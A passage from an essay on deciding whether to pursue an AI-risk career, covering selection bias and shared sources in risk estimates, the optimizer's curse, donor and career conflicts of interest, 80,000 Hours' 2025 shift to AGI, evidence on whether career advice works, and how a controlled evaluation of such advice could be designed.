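- Her savings, health or family life falls below the minimum she set.

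The last of these should make her act at once. For the rest, she could review the plan once a year and before any deadline that closes off an option, such as the expiry of a deferred offer. She should recalculate the payoffs each time, because they change. After four years, she would need only two more to finish the doctorate, so the chance of early arrival would have to be higher than at the start to justify leaving.

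## Bias and self-interest in the maps

The 27% line is useful to the student only if the estimates she compares with it aren't skewed, and estimates can be skewed without anyone lying. People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it, and once they do, they tend to borrow each other's figures. Ranking risks also tends to exaggerate whichever one comes first. Some of the people who make the rankings would lose money or a job if the rankings changed.

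### Who ends up studying a risk

Suppose 1,000 people read a book about AI risk, and afterwards 700 put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, 200 at 3% and 100 at 20%. If 1%, 10% and 50% of these groups, respectively, go to work on AI risk, the field gains 7, 20 and 50 people. The median recruit's estimate is then 20%, compared with 0.5% for the median reader, even though nobody has learned anything new since finishing the book.

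People who leave the field can widen the gap. A researcher who decides that the risk is small has little reason to stay, and the next survey of the field won't include her.

Selection affects sceptics too. Few people spend months reading about a danger they find absurd, so the least worried people may also be the least informed. This makes it hard to say how much of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from selection. Recent progress in AI surprised the experts less than the superforecasters, so knowledge probably explains some of the gap.

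An institute could learn more by asking people for their estimates before they enter the field and again two years later. If those who started at 20% still say 20%, their agreement mostly reflects who joined. If accountants who came for the salary go from 0.5% to 10%, they may have been convinced by something they learned or swayed by their colleagues' opinions.

### How one estimate turns into several

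Similar figures that the student finds in several places may all rest on one person's judgement, even if they look like separate estimates. Shulman and Thornley's 17% chance of catastrophe comes mostly from Ord's 1 in 6. 80,000 Hours, where Ord is a trustee, also reproduces his figure.

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Their average is then as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, the average of ten forecasters is about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones.

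It can be sensible to adopt an estimate from someone who knows more, but it is a mistake to count the copy as new evidence. Copying can also change what a number means. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, although it includes catastrophes that people survive. Bad estimates can also persist. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* found that people in the field often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

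### Why the top-ranked option disappoints

Suppose two problems each have a true score of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 too low. In three of the four equally likely results, at least one problem gets 14, and in the fourth, both get 6. The highest estimate therefore averages (14 + 14 + 14 + 6)/4 = 12, although both true scores are 10 and neither estimate is biased.

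*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Choosing the option with the highest estimate partly selects for estimates that are too high. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and the estimates are typically off by 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. The table gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values, using the figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*.

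| Gap between one option and the next | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The same thing would happen with 80,000 Hours' scores. If each of a problem's three scores is typically off by one point, its total is typically off by about 1.7. Among three equally pressing problems, the one ranked first would score about 1.5 points too high and look five times as pressing as it is. This affects the student even if she ranks nothing herself, because she is considering AI policy rather than supervolcanoes as a result of other people ranking AI first.

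A ranking can also favour the options people know least about, because the estimates for those options have the largest errors. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which showed that if some estimates are much less reliable than others, the top-ranked option can predictably be the wrong one. The commenter worries that this applies to comparisons between AI safety and better-understood causes.

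Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts from what such options are typically worth, then moves towards each new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Suppose a danger of this kind typically has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, give or take a factor of ten. Suppose also that Ord's estimate for AI is reliable to within a factor of ten, and his estimate for nuclear war to within a factor of about three. On a logarithmic scale, the student should then go half of the way from the typical figure to Ord's for AI, and 80% of the way for nuclear war. Her median estimates would be about 0.3% for AI and 0.06% for nuclear war. AI still comes first, but its lead falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 5. (Expected-value calculations use averages instead of medians. These would be about 1.2% and 0.11%, a factor of 11.)

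But the 1 in 10,000 is invented. If she had started from 1 in 1,000, her median for AI would have been 1%. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019) argues that the curse is most worrying where people understand the uncertainty poorly, and that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic there. That seems right about existential risk, since nobody has a record of similar dangers from which to estimate a typical value. The remedy hasn't attracted much attention either. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a statistician who published a similar remedy in 2007, reports that the 2007 paper has received three citations in 20 years.

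A simpler check is to have someone who hasn't seen the ranking make a new estimate for the top-ranked problem. In the example with two problems, the new estimate would be right on average, because nobody chose it for being high.

### Who pays for the maps

Existential-risk research has depended on a few rich donors. Cremer and Kemp compiled a partial list in December 2021. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, supported its $25 million programme on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Musk sat on its advisory board. Cremer and Kemp also counted $196 million in grants on AI risk and $99 million on biosecurity and pandemics in Open Philanthropy's database. The foundation had also given over $14 million to Bostrom's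 institute at Oxford.

Some of these ties affect the student directly. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of 80,000 Hours and is the source of its formula. It also paid for the study of 22 people, helped find the half who were worried, and published the calculation about the master's degree. If she applied for a fellowship in AI policy, the same foundation might be funding it.

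These ties haven't always produced the answers a funder might want. The worried half of that study's participants became less worried, and Muehlhauser found little evidence that the foundation could rely on long-range forecasts. The greater danger may lie in which questions get funded. A foundation might fund ten honest studies of how AI could cause a catastrophe and none of how often such fears have been mistaken.

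*Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, a critic's essay, describes close ties among several effective altruism projects run by one charity, Effective Ventures. One project recommended donating to funds that the charity itself ran, and in July 2021 one of those funds granted $177,000 to another project, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The charity's website introducing effective altruism linked to 80,000 Hours, which was then also one of its projects, but not to a rival career adviser, Probably Good. The grant may have been a good one, but donors would have had more reason to trust it if someone outside the charity had made the decision.

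AI companies may soon be a larger source of money. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025), a member of the effective altruism community reports that many people in the AI industry plan to donate, and that Anthropic's staff might soon be able to sell shares. Suppose a safety group gets 60% of its budget from people whose wealth is in AI shares and who give in proportion to that wealth. A law that halved the value of the shares would cut the group's budget by 30%. The group might still support the law, but it would have a financial reason not to.

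### A career that needs the danger

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Guzey worries more about salaries than about donors. He cites the writer Patrick MacKenzie's remark that if you want a problem solved, you make it someone's project, and if you don't, you make it someone's job. A department assigned to a problem will report progress every year, add that the problem is more pressing than ever, and ask for more staff. Guzey thinks people who have built a career on AI risk will keep believing in it because they would have nothing else if the risk disappeared. He makes an exception for an asteroid due to hit Earth in ten years, because people would deal with it and move on.

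Public health offers some evidence against him. Health workers spent years eliminating smallpox, even though many of them had jobs because of it. After the last natural case in 1977, many went on to work on other diseases. The charity now called March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects once vaccines had largely beaten the disease in the United States. Fire services likewise campaigned for smoke alarms and stricter building rules, which is partly why the United States has fewer than half as many fires as in the late 1970s. Its fire departments now answer far more medical calls than fire calls.

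People can solve the problem they are paid to work on. Their organisations often then survive by finding another problem, as Guzey might expect, but this is harmless if the new problem is real.

His argument applies more strongly to existential risk because exaggerated claims are harder to catch there. Anyone can count smallpox cases or fires, but nobody can measure how much the danger from AI has fallen. This is a reason to expect people to overstate the danger, but not to leave it unsolved, since they would die too if AI killed everyone.

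Guzey also regrets the diseases these people might have cured instead. That loss is real, but whether it was worth accepting depends on the size of the danger, which he doesn't try to estimate. His better point is that talking about a powerful technology, unlike talking about an asteroid, can increase the danger by attracting people who want to build it. He cites Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, may have done more than anyone to bring AGI closer. Yudkowsky's warnings interested people in AI, helped inspire Altman to start OpenAI and helped DeepMind raise its early funding.

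The student can weaken the incentive Guzey describes by keeping other career options open. If she could move from AI policy to health policy at a similar salary, she would lose less by changing her mind.

### Interests on every side

AI companies can gain from frightening claims. If a company warns that its next system could endanger humanity, it is also telling investors that the system will be extraordinarily powerful. It may also favour strict rules that it can afford to follow and a smaller rival can't. But the same warning could scare customers away or persuade a government to stop the release, so it isn't obvious whether the company benefits from giving it.

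Other firms gain from playing down the danger. A company that would have to pay for safety tests or delay a product saves money if politicians dismiss the risk as science fiction. Developers who let anyone download their models would lose more than most from a licensing law. A chip maker sells fewer chips if governments limit the size of training runs.

Academics have interests as well. Researchers in climate science, global health or the present-day harms of AI compete with existential-risk researchers for grants, students and public attention. Someone who has spent 20 years on malaria may sincerely believe that AI risk is a distraction, and would also benefit if funders agreed. Writers who debunk popular fears can build an audience that expects them to keep doing it.

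The student is biased too. Once she has accepted the policy job, she will probably find arguments that AI will arrive early more convincing than before. If she has enrolled in the doctorate, she may prefer to hear that it will arrive late.

### What a motive shows

None of these interests makes a claim false. When titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, readers could check the formula whatever they thought of either side. But they can't check a company's description of an unreleased system, or a forecaster's intuition, in the same way. The student has to take these on trust, so it matters whether the company or forecaster would have said the same thing if it weren't true.

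Suppose someone choosing a career gives a serious danger from AI a 10% chance. An independent adviser would warn her 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it weren't, so a warning raises her estimate to 31%. Another adviser, whose job depends on the danger, would warn her 95% of the time if it were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't. A warning from him alone would raise her estimate only from 10% to 12%. His warning is weak evidence of serious danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

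If the second adviser told her there was no serious danger, her estimate would fall to just under 3%, the same as if the independent adviser had said so. People are more believable when they speak against their own interests. A safety researcher should therefore be believed more readily when she lowers her estimate of the risk than when she raises it, and an AI company more readily when it reports a dangerous fault in its own product than when it reports none.

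### Cremer and Kemp's wider criticism

Cremer and Kemp had something to lose when they first posted their critique, *Democratising Risk*, in December 2021. The paper lists their positions at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which depended on the kind of donors Cremer and Kemp were criticising.

In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk began with a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being). They object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a billion years of peaceful, equal life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though most people would probably not. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers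 accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's search for single hazards that could kill everyone, because disasters usually do the most damage where institutions are weak, populations are exposed and responses are bad. They think people rank AI above climate change partly because having less evidence about AI makes it easier to tell a complete story of how it ends in extinction. They criticize the field for assuming that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, and give as a counterexample a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research.

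Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that fear of extinction could itself do harm. Governments often take emergency powers and keep them. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size of the disaster. They also describe a proposal in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to have everybody wear cameras and microphones that the authorities monitor, so that nobody could misuse a devastating invention. Defenders reply that Bostrom was describing what it might take to survive if such an invention were easy to make. That is a fair defense of Bostrom, but an autocrat could adopt the surveillance even if no such invention were easy to make.

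Cremer followed the paper with a post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, about how people had treated it. Some had discouraged its publication, and the authors had worried about losing funding. In the replies, MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help find money for similar criticism. Another reply said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders had not spoken for Open Philanthropy. These replies are somewhat reassuring, but a young researcher still can't tell how a funder will treat her next application, and may keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed her criticism.

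Other readers thought the paper was poorly argued. One complained that it covered too much and ignored the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Another pointed out that nearly half of all children might die in a future without industry, which is hard to call good on any view.

People can also reach many of the field's conclusions without accepting its founders' philosophy. If someone wants 8 billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, but gives future people only 1% of the weight of people now, the future is still worth ten times as much to them as the present century. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on preventing catastrophes doesn't rely on the value of distant generations. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is therefore strongest against the definition of existential risk and drastic remedies, and weaker against working on pandemics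 or AI.

### Remedies

Disclosing an interest is easy and shows readers where to be careful, but not how much to discount what they read. It can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount their advice enough. Career advisers should still say who funds them, but readers shouldn't assume that disclosure protects them from biased advice.

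Outside review helps more because it can correct the estimate itself. Smith and Winkler's table exists because a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out an error in their original paper, which gave the average overestimate for a gap of 1 as 0.22 instead of 0.54. Payments for finding mistakes, like the $500 titotal received for finding some in the *AI 2027* model, may also attract reviewers. A reviewer who hopes for a grant from the people under review is less useful, so someone else should choose and pay the reviewer.

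More funders would help for the same reason. In the replies to Cremer's post, one commenter argued that repeated rejection would be better evidence that the work was bad if funders judged applications separately. Rejection by a single funder might only mean that one person disliked the conclusion. The commenter also warned that funders who agree about everything are no better than one, and that funders who disagree too much may pay for work the others consider harmful.

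Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to discuss and approve policies against existential risk. Citizens are well placed to decide which risks they would accept and how much freedom they would give up to reduce them. They are less suited to estimating the risks, since the educated public did much worse than the other forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A citizens' assembly could therefore hear from forecasters who disagree and then choose between policies without settling the probabilities itself.

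Cremer has also proposed that, within five years, the effective altruism community should decide collectively how to spend its donors' money, starting with experiments on small sums. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* calls large-scale democratic control of the money confused at best and highly destructive at worst. A commenter on the essay replies that the workers deserve some say, because a fair division would credit part of the money to them. Donors can refuse to hand over control whoever is right about ownership, so the small experiments seem more likely to happen than large-scale democratic control.

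Scored forecasts give people a reason to be accurate instead of alarming or reassuring. An adviser who expects AI to replace most junior researchers by 2029 could publish a probability now, and readers could score it in 2029. Scoring wouldn't settle whether she was right about extinction, but it would expose someone who has predicted every year since 2023 that AGI is two years away.

Opponents who meet to find the questions that divide them won't necessarily end up with closer estimates, as the study of 22 people found. But meeting can still reveal which assumptions their disagreement depends on, and a biased person has more trouble hiding a weak argument from someone looking for one. The next such study could let each side choose its own members and have a funder with no position on AI pay them equally. The student could try a small version of this before she decides, by asking one person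 who works on AI risk and one who left the field to read her reasons and mark the weakest.

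## What has come of following such guidance

Two critical readers could improve the student's reasoning, but they couldn't tell her how things usually turn out for people who follow this kind of advice. Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from 80,000 Hours, which has advised people for more than a decade and recently reorganised its work around a forecast about AI.

### The 2025 change of strategy

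80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also did new research on careers in other fields until 2025. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains why it stopped. Its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that people had a better chance of influencing AI before governments settled on laws. They planned to keep old articles online but write almost nothing new unless it helped AI go well. They also planned to set a higher bar for listing jobs in other areas on the job board.

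The organisation acknowledged that this bet might fail. It expected other problems to become more neglected and invited people to start advice services for fields such as nuclear security.

80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum in March, and readers raised several objections. One reader was enthusiastic about the AI work but wanted a separate organisation to do it, because newer advisers couldn't soon replace a trusted service that covered many causes. She added that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website, but had limited staff time and wanted the existing site to reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

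Another reader, who worked on AI full time, thought the case for focusing on AI was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to one cause. He cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have got involved if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. The head of the website agreed that the audience might shrink, but thought the change could still do more good because some careers have far more impact than others.

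A third reader asked 80,000 Hours to name in advance the results that would make it return to its old approach, such as AI models failing a particular test by 2030. The organisation said it planned to identify warning signs, but its announcement didn't list any. That was a missed opportunity, because its forecast soon changed. In early 2026, it replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" because it now thought 2030–2035 more likely than any time before 2030. It kept the strategy, which is reasonable if AI will still be the most pressing problem when AGI arrives in, say, 2033. Someone who left a degree in 2025 because of the earlier date has more reason to reconsider than the organisation does.

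### How often the advice changes careers

80,000 Hours has counted career changes in different ways. Its *End of year update on plan changes* gives a total of 1,854 by November 2016. That included anyone who said the organisation had changed the career they *intended* to pursue, in a way they thought would do more good.

The organisation later adopted a stricter test. A person had to have taken a different job or course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organisation had increased their impact, and 266 of them passed this test. Staff judged 19 of these cases most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive. If all 266 people had been exactly at the 30% threshold, the advice would have caused about 80 of the changes.

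The survey can't show how often advice works. 80,000 Hours advertised it to newsletter readers and podcast listeners, and emailed people whom staff had already recorded as successes. The survey also had no comparison group. Staff did email some people they had turned down for advice, but these people probably differed from accepted applicants even before the advice.

The staff member who used to run 80,000 Hours' evaluations acknowledged their limits in a discussion of the organisation's review for 2021 and 2022. The best single measure took hundreds of hours to produce and lagged by years, and staff often disagreed about how to rate the same case. Many ratings came from interviews by 80,000 Hours staff, whom interviewees may have wanted to please.

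Employers can provide better evidence. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 491 searches for candidates since 2023 had led to 24 known hires that might not have happened otherwise, about one for every 20 searches. Fifteen of these hires came in the first half of 2025 and were people who hadn't applied and whom the employers hadn't been considering. The job board produces more hires, but what would have happened without it is harder to determine. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 organisations that found about 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. The number of weaker applicants had also grown since 2024.

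The organisation pays for these evaluations itself, and it admits that it framed its 2025 review more positively than it would have framed a longer one. But it also reports in that review that, after spending $4.8 million on marketing over two and a half years, staff concluded that their advertisements weren't attracting promising people as cheaply as they had hoped, and cut the budget.

Outside surveys also find that 80,000 Hours is influential. In the 2024 EA Survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents named it as important for getting involved, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Only personal connections were named more often as one of those largest influences. But 80,000 Hours also helps recruit the respondents. In 2020, 465 people, or 22.6% of the sample, reached the survey through its links, according to Rethink Priorities'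 *Demographics*.

If the same share did so in 2024, and all of them named 80,000 Hours on both questions, then 47% of the other respondents still named it as important for getting involved, but only 15% named it as a major influence on their impact. So recruitment can't explain all of the organisation's apparent influence, though it could explain much of the second result. People who tried the advice and then left the community are unlikely to have answered.

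Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* has a more serious version of this problem. The foundation, a major funder of 80,000 Hours, surveyed people whom its staff and advisers thought were likely to do especially valuable work. It found that 80,000 Hours was among the seven organisations and individuals that had influenced them most. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had probably missed many people doing valuable work, but it also had no way to find people whom the advice had failed. If 80,000 Hours had helped 50 people and misdirected 500, the survey could have found only the 50.

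AI safety training programmes face a similar difficulty. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and has received funding from Open Philanthropy, has reported that about 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety. But it accepts only a small share of applicants, and strong applicants may find such work anyway. If 60% of those it narrowly rejected also ended up in the field, about one in five of its alumni would be working there because of the programme.

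How successful such guidance appears also depends on when its results are counted. High Impact Professionals, a career programme that Coefficient Giving supports, later removed a few career changes from its total because they had never happened. 80,000 Hours used to present Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as a good example of earning to give, and an evaluation in 2021 would probably have ranked him among the organisation's greatest successes. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

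### The people who moved early

Todd told 80,000 Hours that people who moved into AI in 2015 or 2016 now often hold senior posts. This is his main evidence that starting early helps, but he doesn't say how many people moved. If 40 of them are senior today, that would be an excellent record out of 80, but if 800 moved, most of them would now be doing something else, and Todd would be much less likely to meet those people at work.

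Some of the 40 might also have become senior if they had stayed where they were, since ten years is long enough for a capable person to rise in many professions.

The field's growth makes the comparison with today even harder. If 100 people worked on AI risk when someone joined and 3,000 do now, 29 out of 30 people in the field joined later. The student would be in the same position only if the field grew from 3,000 people to 90,000. She might still do well, but she can't expect to be promoted just because she joined early.

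80,000 Hours could find out what happened to the people who changed their career plans early. Its 2016 total of 1,854 reported changes covers many causes and includes plans that people may never have carried out, but it implies that there is a list of those who reported them. Someone could try to trace everyone on that list today, including those who never started and those who left.

### More jobs and more applicants

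McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022, an increase of roughly 40% a year. His count is lower than the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours gives, probably because people define the field differently.

Interest has grown too. The table uses figures from the 80,000 Hours review, which cover all the causes it advises on.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
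|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks per vacancy | 81 | 100 | 175 |
| Applications for career advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Applications per call | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

Not every click leads to a job application, and some of the increase in clicks came from improvements to the website. But applications for advice grew tenfold in four years while the number of vacancies tripled. 80,000 Hours also says that the number of worthwhile jobs is the main limit on its headhunting, which suggests that good openings are scarcer than people who want them.

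Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find staff. Besides the managers and accountants mentioned earlier, Todd says they are short of people who can work in communications, policy and government. The evidence for such claims is thin. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) questioned 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism organisations about the skills they needed. A shorter version sent to other organisations got only seven replies.

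When a reader asked why good applicants kept failing, Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, explained how both complaints can be true. Many people have impressive qualifications but lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. An organisation may also need more people in principle but have nobody to manage them. More beginners wouldn't solve either problem, though an experienced manager might let an organisation hire several of them.

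The student already has an offer, so she is past the hardest stage. If she turns it down for the doctorate, she shouldn't assume she will get another offer in 2032.

### Failed searches and abandoned plans

Someone without an offer may have to apply for a long time. If each application takes ten hours and has a 2% chance of success, she would still have a 36% chance of having no job after 50 applications, which would take about three months of full-time work. In *After One Year of Applying for EA Jobs* (2019), an anonymous writer described applying for 20 positions at effective altruism organisations without being hired.

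Nobody seems to have counted the people who left a degree or a secure job for this work and then failed to find a place in it. The harm depends partly on what they can go back to. A programmer who loses six months may recover quickly. A doctoral student who gave up her funding may not get it back, and someone who moved abroad for a one-year fellowship could lose a visa as well as a salary when it ends.

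The search can also be distressing in ways that an ordinary job search isn't. Someone who believes AI may soon kill everyone, and can't get a job helping to prevent it, may feel responsible for a disaster she has no way to influence. She may also have lost friends or a relationship because she moved or talked about little else. Surveys of whether advice increased a person's impact won't measure these harms.

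Todd is open about how competitive the jobs are. For people who get no offers, he recommends spending a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or helping from their existing job, for instance by donating. This advice is sensible, but it would help more if people heard it before they resigned. An adviser could ask how many months of savings a person has and suggest a date to stop searching.

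### Helping the companies they meant to restrain

Other critics are more worried about the people who do find jobs. An engineer who joins an AI company to make it safer may also help it build more powerful systems. One critic complained to 80,000 Hours that it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some looked more like lobbying or engineering support.

Benjamin Hilton, then a researcher at 80,000 Hours, said that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, even outside its safety team. He thought a careful company might greatly reduce existential risk, and that a leading company was one of the best places to learn technical skills. But he was less confident that employees could push a company towards safer decisions, and he considered some jobs at these companies harmful.

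His doubt about employees' influence matters a lot because, if the student couldn't change what the company did, the main benefit of working there would be skills she could use elsewhere later. Meanwhile, she would be helping the company compete, and an exceptional engineer could help it much more than whoever it would have hired instead.

The argument sharpened in July 2024. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) called OpenAI manipulative and reckless and accused it of neglecting existential safety. He thought 80,000 Hours shouldn't give it free help with recruitment. He was less sure about Anthropic, though he personally opposed listing its jobs too.

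Barnes replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety. 80,000 Hours had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, after news stories about the company the previous month. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement. He thought people could still do a lot of good in these jobs, and that talented candidates should have the chance to take them.

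Critics answered that readers who trusted 80,000 Hours would treat a listing as an endorsement, whatever it intended. Some were especially angry that the listings had no warning about how OpenAI treated its employees. One person who organised AI safety groups considered telling people not to trust the advice until 80,000 Hours added warnings. Another commenter suggested splitting the job board into two sections, one for employers that 80,000 Hours endorsed and one for any job that might be useful.

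Barnes is right to distinguish safety jobs from other jobs, since an information security specialist who stops thieves from copying a dangerous system does different work from an engineer who makes the next system more powerful. But the critics were right that people read a list of jobs as a list of recommendations. Putting the two kinds of job in separate sections would have let readers see them all without making that mistake.

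None of this shows whether safety-minded recruits have made AI companies more dangerous overall. To find out, someone would have to examine what the recruits worked on, which decisions they changed and who would otherwise have had their jobs. The companies hold most of that information.

### Pandemic specialists in 2020

People who trained for AI risk have not yet faced the event they prepared for. Many pandemic specialists faced theirs in 2020, and their experience shows how expertise can succeed or fail in an emergency.

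Barney Graham's group at the US National Institutes of Health had spent years working on coronavirus vaccines before Covid-19 appeared. In 2017, the group published a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best prepares the immune system. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and Graham's group and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. They could move so quickly because they had already done the slow research, but testing the vaccine on enough people still took most of the year.

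Helen Chu, a doctor in Seattle, was equally well prepared but had less freedom to act. Her team was already collecting nasal swabs for a flu study, and she asked for permission to test them for the coronavirus. Officials refused, because the laboratory wasn't certified to diagnose patients and the volunteers had agreed only to flu research. In late February, her team ran the tests anyway and found the virus in a teenager who hadn't travelled abroad. Officials soon told the laboratory to stop.

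South Korea had removed a similar obstacle in advance. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, it changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had a handful of cases, officials asked companies to develop a test, and they approved the first one about a week later.

Experts could also be right without persuading the people in charge. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported a public appeal for health authorities to take airborne spread of COVID-19 more seriously. Many of them knew a great deal about how particles move through air, but the World Health Organization was slow to change its advice.

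The student can't estimate her chances of being useful from these cases, because they are well-known examples rather than a survey of everyone who trained for a pandemic. They do suggest that she should think about permission as well as knowledge. If she studied how to detect hidden abilities in AI systems, she might end up like Chu, with a good test and no permission to use it. In the policy job, she could work on a law that gives independent testers access before an emergency.

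### How to find out whether guidance works

A good study would begin before anyone received advice. Researchers would record each person's plans, savings, health and other job offers, so that they wouldn't have to rely on people's memories of what they would have done. They would also need a comparable group who got no advice.

80,000 Hours could create a comparison group because it turns away so many applicants for its advising calls. It could accept the strongest, reject those it couldn't help, and choose among the rest by lottery. Suppose 15% of the lottery winners take a relevant job within two years, compared with 10% of the losers. Researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Advising 680 winners would take roughly half the calls the organisation makes in a year.

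Even a lottery could mislead, because an advised person might take a job that an unadvised person would otherwise have got. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). Across 235 local job markets in ten French regions, they randomly varied the share of young, educated job seekers who were offered intensive help. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded and came partly at the expense of job seekers who hadn't been offered help, so the programme seemed to do very little good overall.

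The same thing could easily happen in AI safety, where many people compete for a limited number of jobs. Advisers can't copy the French design exactly, because the field is close to a single international market, but they could ask employers who came second for each job, what that person did next, and whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

Researchers should then follow everyone for ten years, including people who stop answering emails. At two, five and ten years, they could ask about work, income, debt, health and family life, and whether people would make the same choice again. Someone other than the adviser and its main funder should ask the questions and publish the results, whatever they are.

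It would still be hardest to measure whether the work made a catastrophe less likely. Independent specialists could judge samples of the work without knowing who had received advice, and check whether any government or company had used it. If advised people got more AI safety jobs but their work was no more useful than what the runners-up would have done, the advice would have changed careers without reducing the risk.
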